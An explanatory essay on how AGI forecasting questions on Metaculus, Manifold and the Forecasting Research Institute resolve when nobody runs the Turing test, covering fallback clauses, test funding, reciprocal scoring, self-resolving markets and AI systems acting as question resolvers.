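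The distinction matters because a question's criteria could be met before or after AGI in the usual sense arrives. All the conversation and exam tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to run a project for a month. In that case, AGI in the usual sense would come after the published date. Or a system could take over most office work before anyone tests it on a model car. A Manifold market with seven traders gave a 76% chance that the general question would be "too weak", meaning that it would resolve on a system the market's creator would not call AGI.

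### Working back from a published median

A reader who wants the capability date has to undo the effect of the missing test:

1. Identify the question and the date of the copy, and work out how far ahead of that date the median lies.
2. Check whether a missing test leaves the question open, makes it a No or leads to annulment, and whether a late ruling reaches back.
3. If the question stays open and rulings don't reach back, choose several plausible test rates and solve the two-wait formula for the capability date.
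4. If administrators might annul a yes-or-no question, divide the published odds by *a*/*b*. A published 85% with a ratio of 5 becomes 53%.
5. Compare the result with a forecast from the same date on a question that doesn't need the missing test.

On 26 October 2026, the general question's median forecast was 8 November 2030, about four years ahead. The table shows what that median implies if the capable system and the test each arrive at a constant rate.

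| Assumed tests per year | Implied median for a capable system |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | March 2027 |
| 0.5 | October 2028 |
| 1 | October 2029 |
| 2 | May 2030 |
| Any rate, if the ruling reaches back | About November 2030 |

For the weakly general question, the procedure instead gives a minimum test rate. The median forecast was only ten months ahead, and even if a capable system already existed, a median wait that short would require at least 0.8 qualifying tests, statements or rulings a year. A reader who expects one every five years can't accept September 2027 as the median demonstration date. The forecasters must be expecting faster testing or a backdated ruling, or not thinking about the tests.

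The procedure can't show which of these is true, because one number can't determine both the capability date and the test rate. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumed rate. A second question with a known organizer, such as the wager, can narrow the range, but only if similar people answered both and kept their forecasts up to date. The formulas also describe one person's beliefs, while a community median combines forecasts from people who expect backdating and people who don't, and from careful readers and people who read only the title. The implied date may therefore not match what any of them thinks.

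## How can a question be written so that it resolves without the test?

A question writer can prevent many of these problems by deciding in advance what happens if nobody runs the test. Someone can judge what a system could do, experts can vote, a sponsor can pay for the test, or a platform can score forecasters against one another. The answer then depends on somebody's opinion or money rather than on someone volunteering to run the test.

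### Asking what a system could do

The simplest change is to ask when a system *capable* of passing the test will exist. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) did this when Epoch AI asked it to update its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. It defined the arrival of AGI as the development of a system "capable of passing the adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human" who can consult experts. A top-5% human answers general and specialist questions better than 95% of the population. For the system to pass, at least half the judges must find it more human than at least a third of the human participants.

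Giving the human contestant access to experts makes the machine harder to identify by its specialized knowledge. For example, knowing the exact population of Norway is less suspicious when the human can ask a geographer.

Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave even odds of AGI by years ranging from 2034 to 2060, with an average of 2041. Their average probability was 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. They did not say who would judge whether a system was capable, and they didn't need to, since the forecasts were for a literature review. They also agreed to read the definition "in spirit", partly because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very valuable. Eight colleagues can work that way, but hundreds of strangers competing for points would disagree about what the spirit of the definition was.

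The "AGI When?" market on Manifold, which supplies the date for a "Big Clock" on the site's AI page, has the same gap. It refers traders to Barnett's question and the Kurzweil–Kapor wager for possible test criteria but names no judge, so the market's creator decides. Traders already disagree about what would convince them. One considered the results of UC San Diego's five-minute tests strong evidence that AI could pass a full test, or soon would. Another thought a high-quality test required AI experts as judges, scientists with doctorates as the human participants, and interviews lasting hours.

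Metaculus advises question writers to imagine handing their question to a clairvoyant, a check it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant could see whether anyone holds a Turing test in 2029 and whether the machine passes. But if nobody holds one, the clairvoyant couldn't see whether a machine *would* have passed. A question about capability therefore needs to specify what evidence would be sufficient, as well as who judges it.

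The probability a judge requires before resolving a question can shift the resolution date by years. Suppose a judge thinks in January 2027 that there is an even chance a capable system exists, and the odds double every six months as evidence accumulates. If the judge requires a probability of only 50%, the question resolves immediately. At 90% it resolves in August 2028, and at 95% in February 2029. If the question states the required probability, forecasters can at least account for this.

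### Asking whether experts will agree

Another approach is to ask whether a panel of experts will say that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a question of this kind. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and of *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that:

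- outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would ever agree. Assuming it does, the experts' median year for agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave about an 80% chance of agreement, with a median year of 2047. Because the 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees, someone who held all the experts' median views would reach even odds around 2057. News reports could easily misquote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

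This question can resolve without a Turing test, and the institute already has a routine for asking the panel. But the panel could disappear. It would have to last another 74 years, with new members replacing most of the present ones, and the Loebner contest lasted only 28. The members also need to use the same definition of AGI. A footnote to the survey results describes AGI differently, as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so two panelists could agree on what a machine can do and still vote differently.

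A forecast of a vote also mixes beliefs about machines with beliefs about the voters. The blogger titotal showed this with an earlier question to the same panel, about whether AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster expects the panel to recognize rapid progress 90% of the time, and to report it wrongly 20% of the time when progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

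0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

Someone who read the 36% as a forecast of rapid progress would overstate the forecast by more than half. The institute had asked for the *percentage of panelists* who would choose "rapid", which is yet another quantity, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its report after the criticism.

It also defended asking about the panel. In 2030 people may still disagree about how fast AI progressed, so researchers can't score a direct answer, but they can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a stubborn expert might call progress rapid whatever happened, but that the expert's prediction of colleagues' votes would still be useful. titotal accepted that some questions should be scorable, but pointed out that a 50% forecast could come from someone unsure about AI or from someone who thinks the panel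 votes at random. The suggested remedy was to ask experts for both their own view and the vote they expect from the panel. Asking both would also suit the AGI question, where an 80% forecast could reflect doubt about AGI or about the panel.

### What the same institute asked in 2022

The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament relied on a test. According to Hadshar, who worked with the institute to summarize the tournament's forecasts of AI timelines, 169 people took part over four months. One question was when a unified AI system that could meet four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of." The criteria were close to the Metaculus list for general AI and included the two-hour adversarial Turing test, but had *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model Ferrari.

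Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and experts 2046, while the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040 on the day the tournament's forecasting ended. Because the criteria were so similar, much of the 20-year gap between superforecasters and Metaculus users probably comes from who answered.

Searches found no statement of how the institute meant to resolve the question if nobody ran the Turing test. The word "tested" suggests that the institute would wait for a test, as Metaculus does.

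The tournament also asked forecasters for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, a question that needs only one expert and no test. Superforecasters gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A single judge is easy to find and consult, but Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a successor to judge it if he dies.

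In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 when the definition required cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor or transform the world as profoundly. In the tournament, they had given a higher chance that Bostrom would accept by 2050 that AGI existed. The comparison is rough because the survey had more respondents and no incentives for accuracy, but it suggests that many superforecasters expected Bostrom to accept something less than that definition.

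### Writing a fallback clause

A writer can also keep the test and add a *fallback clause*, which specifies how the question resolves if nobody runs it. Metaculus recommends this for data sources that might stop publishing. For a test, the clause can accept a named substitute, require a committee to rule by a certain date, or set a default outcome. The substitute might never be run either, and the committee may fail to meet. A default always resolves the question, but a default of No treats a machine that nobody tested as one that failed. It makes sense to use all three, in that order.

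Here is one way to repair the general question's Turing test item:

1. A system meets this item if it takes part in a series of 50 two-hour conversations, each with a different judge who is also talking to a human participant, and at least 20 judges pick the system as the human. Judges and participants must know how current AI systems fail, and all parties may send text, images and audio. The organizer must announce the series in advance and publish every result.
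2. If nobody has published such a series by 31 December 2028, one with one-hour conversations also counts, provided it meets the other conditions.
3. Each January from 2029, if no series has settled the item, three people named in the question publish their probabilities that a particular, publicly described system would have passed under part 1. If the median is at least 50%, that system meets the item. Three named alternates replace anyone who doesn't reply within 30 days.
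4. If fewer than three people reply, the item is unmet for that year. If it is still unmet after January 2040, the whole question resolves as "later than 2039".

Luck matters less with this pass mark than in the Loebner or Kurzweil–Kapor designs. A machine that nobody can tell from a human would pass 94% of the time, while one that fools 30% of judges would pass 8%. The organizer has to announce each series, so a developer can't quietly make a dozen attempts and publish the best.

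Suppose a laboratory describes its model in June 2027, the model meets the other three items, and nobody holds the long Turing test. At the end of 2028 a one-hour test becomes acceptable, but nobody holds that either. In January 2029 the panelists answer 30%, 40% and 65%. The median is 40%, so the item is unmet. That summer a university publishes a half-hour test with expert judges, half of whom pick the model as the human. The test is too short to count under part 2, but the panelists can use it as proxy evidence. In January 2030 they answer 55%, 70% and 80%. The median is now 70%, so the model meets the item. Under the existing dating rule, the question could then resolve to June 2027.

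If the university had not run its test either, the panelists would still have had to answer every January. If all six people ignored the question, it would resolve in 2040 instead of at the end of the 22nd century.

The repair has drawbacks. A one-hour test might miss a weakness that appears in the second hour. Part 3 replaces a test result with three people's opinions. It also favors Yes, because one high median settles the item and later panels can't reverse it. Requiring a median of 50% two years in a row would reduce that bias. The default could also give the wrong answer for a capable machine that the panel never assessed. On Metaculus, the three panelists would probably have to serve as a Resolution Council, because the site's guidelines otherwise let only administrators resolve questions.

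### Paying for the test in advance

None of this would be necessary if somebody guaranteed that the test would be run. At the pay rates assumed earlier for the long Turing test, the 50-conversation series would cost about $42,000. The judges and participants would work a total of 300 hours, and the organizers about 240.

Before the question opened, a platform or a pair of bettors would have to commit to:

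- the full cost, held by someone who can't withdraw it, because the Winograd contest lost its sponsor;
- an organizer with no stake in the result, and a replacement;
- a test date, and a rule for choosing which system to test;
- access to that system until the date, with the developer's agreement if it might retire the model;
- publication of the result, whatever it is.

Small bets can't cover the cost of a test like this. Marcus and Brundage pledged $22,000 between them, about half its cost. A large market could afford it more easily. Traders had about $1 million at stake on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold, and a fee of roughly 4% on that sum would have paid for a test of this size, though it might have driven some traders away.

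A platform could also use a lottery to choose which tests to fund. Suppose it has 20 yes-or-no questions that each need a $42,000 test. It promises to fund two, draws them at random after forecasting closes, and annuls the rest. This cuts the cost from $840,000 to $84,000, but the platform gives up the answers to the other 18 questions. Since the draw has nothing to do with the answers, annulment is equally likely for a Yes and a No, and forecasters still do best by entering what they believe on all 20.

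### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some questions would be too expensive to settle even with a lottery. *Long list of AI questions* separates questions fit for a forecasting tournament from those nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, although its compilers call the boundary "fairly arbitrary". For the second kind, researchers have developed ways to reward forecasters without observing an outcome.

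In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two independent groups. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group and earns more the closer their prediction is. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

A preprint reports two studies of reciprocal scoring. The first used questions with real answers and randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored on what happened, and both groups did better than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. In the second study, superforecasters predicted how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their forecasts converged on a ranking of the policies that the researchers thought stood up well in hindsight.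 The first study is better evidence because its researchers could check forecasts against facts, but neither involved a question like the arrival of AGI.

Reciprocal scoring also avoids a problem with conditional questions. Suppose a platform asks whether an AI will pass a two-hour test if someone holds one before 2031, and annuls the question if nobody does. Organizers may be more willing to hold the test when they expect a pass. If there is a 50% chance that a capable system exists, and someone holds the test 40% of the time when it does but only 10% of the time when it doesn't, the best forecast is 80%. To avoid a similar distortion with COVID policies, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same. A platform could likewise ask how a named system would do if a university tested it tomorrow,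 and pay the forecasters even if no university did.

The known weakness is that forecasters can earn the full reward by agreeing on a wrong answer. In the preprint's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious modeling and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without doing any work. In either case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, and if all expect careful research to lead to the same number.

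Private knowledge is another problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from using a fact the other group won't find. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

Large groups don't help if everyone shares the same bias. The preprint proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, so that nobody expects the others to be biased. This is a weak safeguard for questions about AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year, though some experts he spoke to don't think there is a problem. Suppose a forecaster believes a system has a 60% chance of passing the Turing test but expects the other group's median to be 30%. Reciprocal scoring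 rewards her for entering 30%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend the method for long-range scenarios that are hard to score objectively, where it may be better than no incentive.

A *self-resolving market* applies a similar idea to people who forecast one after another. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, each forecaster sees all earlier forecasts and adds one. The market then ends with a fixed probability. If that probability is 2%, the market lasts for 50 forecasts on average. The last few people receive a flat fee, and the final forecast stands in for the truth when the market pays everyone else. Someone who moves the forecast from *q*₀ to *q* earns

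*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)),

where *r* is the final forecast. Moving it from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 80%, and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. If everyone lazily repeats the same number, they all earn zero, so the matching answers that would win Anna, Bob and Charlie a prize are worth nothing here.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if the others are honest. The final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because the person making it has seen everyone else's contribution. The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs, and have pieces of evidence that are independent of one another given the true answer. The result is theoretical, and the researchers say earlier experiments with related methods had mixed results.

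Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when a Turing test is never held, because all the forecasters would be reading the same few studies. In the earlier example, a pass on an easy short test should raise a forecaster's probability from 50% to 61%. If ten forecasters in turn raised the market's probability because of that one study, each mistaking the earlier increases for separate evidence, it would reach 99%. The market would then reward the early forecasters for a conclusion that the study can't support.

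### Letting AI systems settle the question

AI systems could take over some of the administrators' work. The best available evidence on how well they resolve questions comes from Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, who tested their own company's system. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved 1,499 questions. They disagreed on 131, and for those an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an answer.

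The system made four errors in the sample of 100 questions that an expert checked: it missed the two annulments mentioned earlier, wrongly resolved one question as Yes, and wrongly resolved another as No. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question by hand, even with help from AI, so automation could save a platform a lot of time.

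The figure probably overstates how well the system would do on AGI questions. Before the test, FutureSearch discarded every question that another AI agent was not "very certainly" able to resolve automatically. Most of the remaining questions were about policy, markets, courts and world events, where official announcements or news reports usually supply an answer. The Gemini agents on their own would not have annulled any questions. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to the agents' tendency to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source. Such an agent might accept a headline about a five-minute test as proof that a machine had passed a two-hour one.

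An AI system could instead serve on the panel in part 3 of the repaired criterion and estimate whether a machine would have passed. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But how a machine would do in a test nobody has held is a conditional question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse, and the experts Alexander consulted still rated them below top superforecasters. An AI panelist would also need to come from a company with no stake in the answer.

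For now, AI resolvers are better suited to searching for evidence that people overlook, such as an APPS score in the appendix of a technical report. A platform could run that search every week at little cost. But if the search finds nothing, the resolver has to determine that the result doesn't exist and apply the fallback clause. FutureSearch's system failed to annul two questions, both of which should have been annulled because data was missing.
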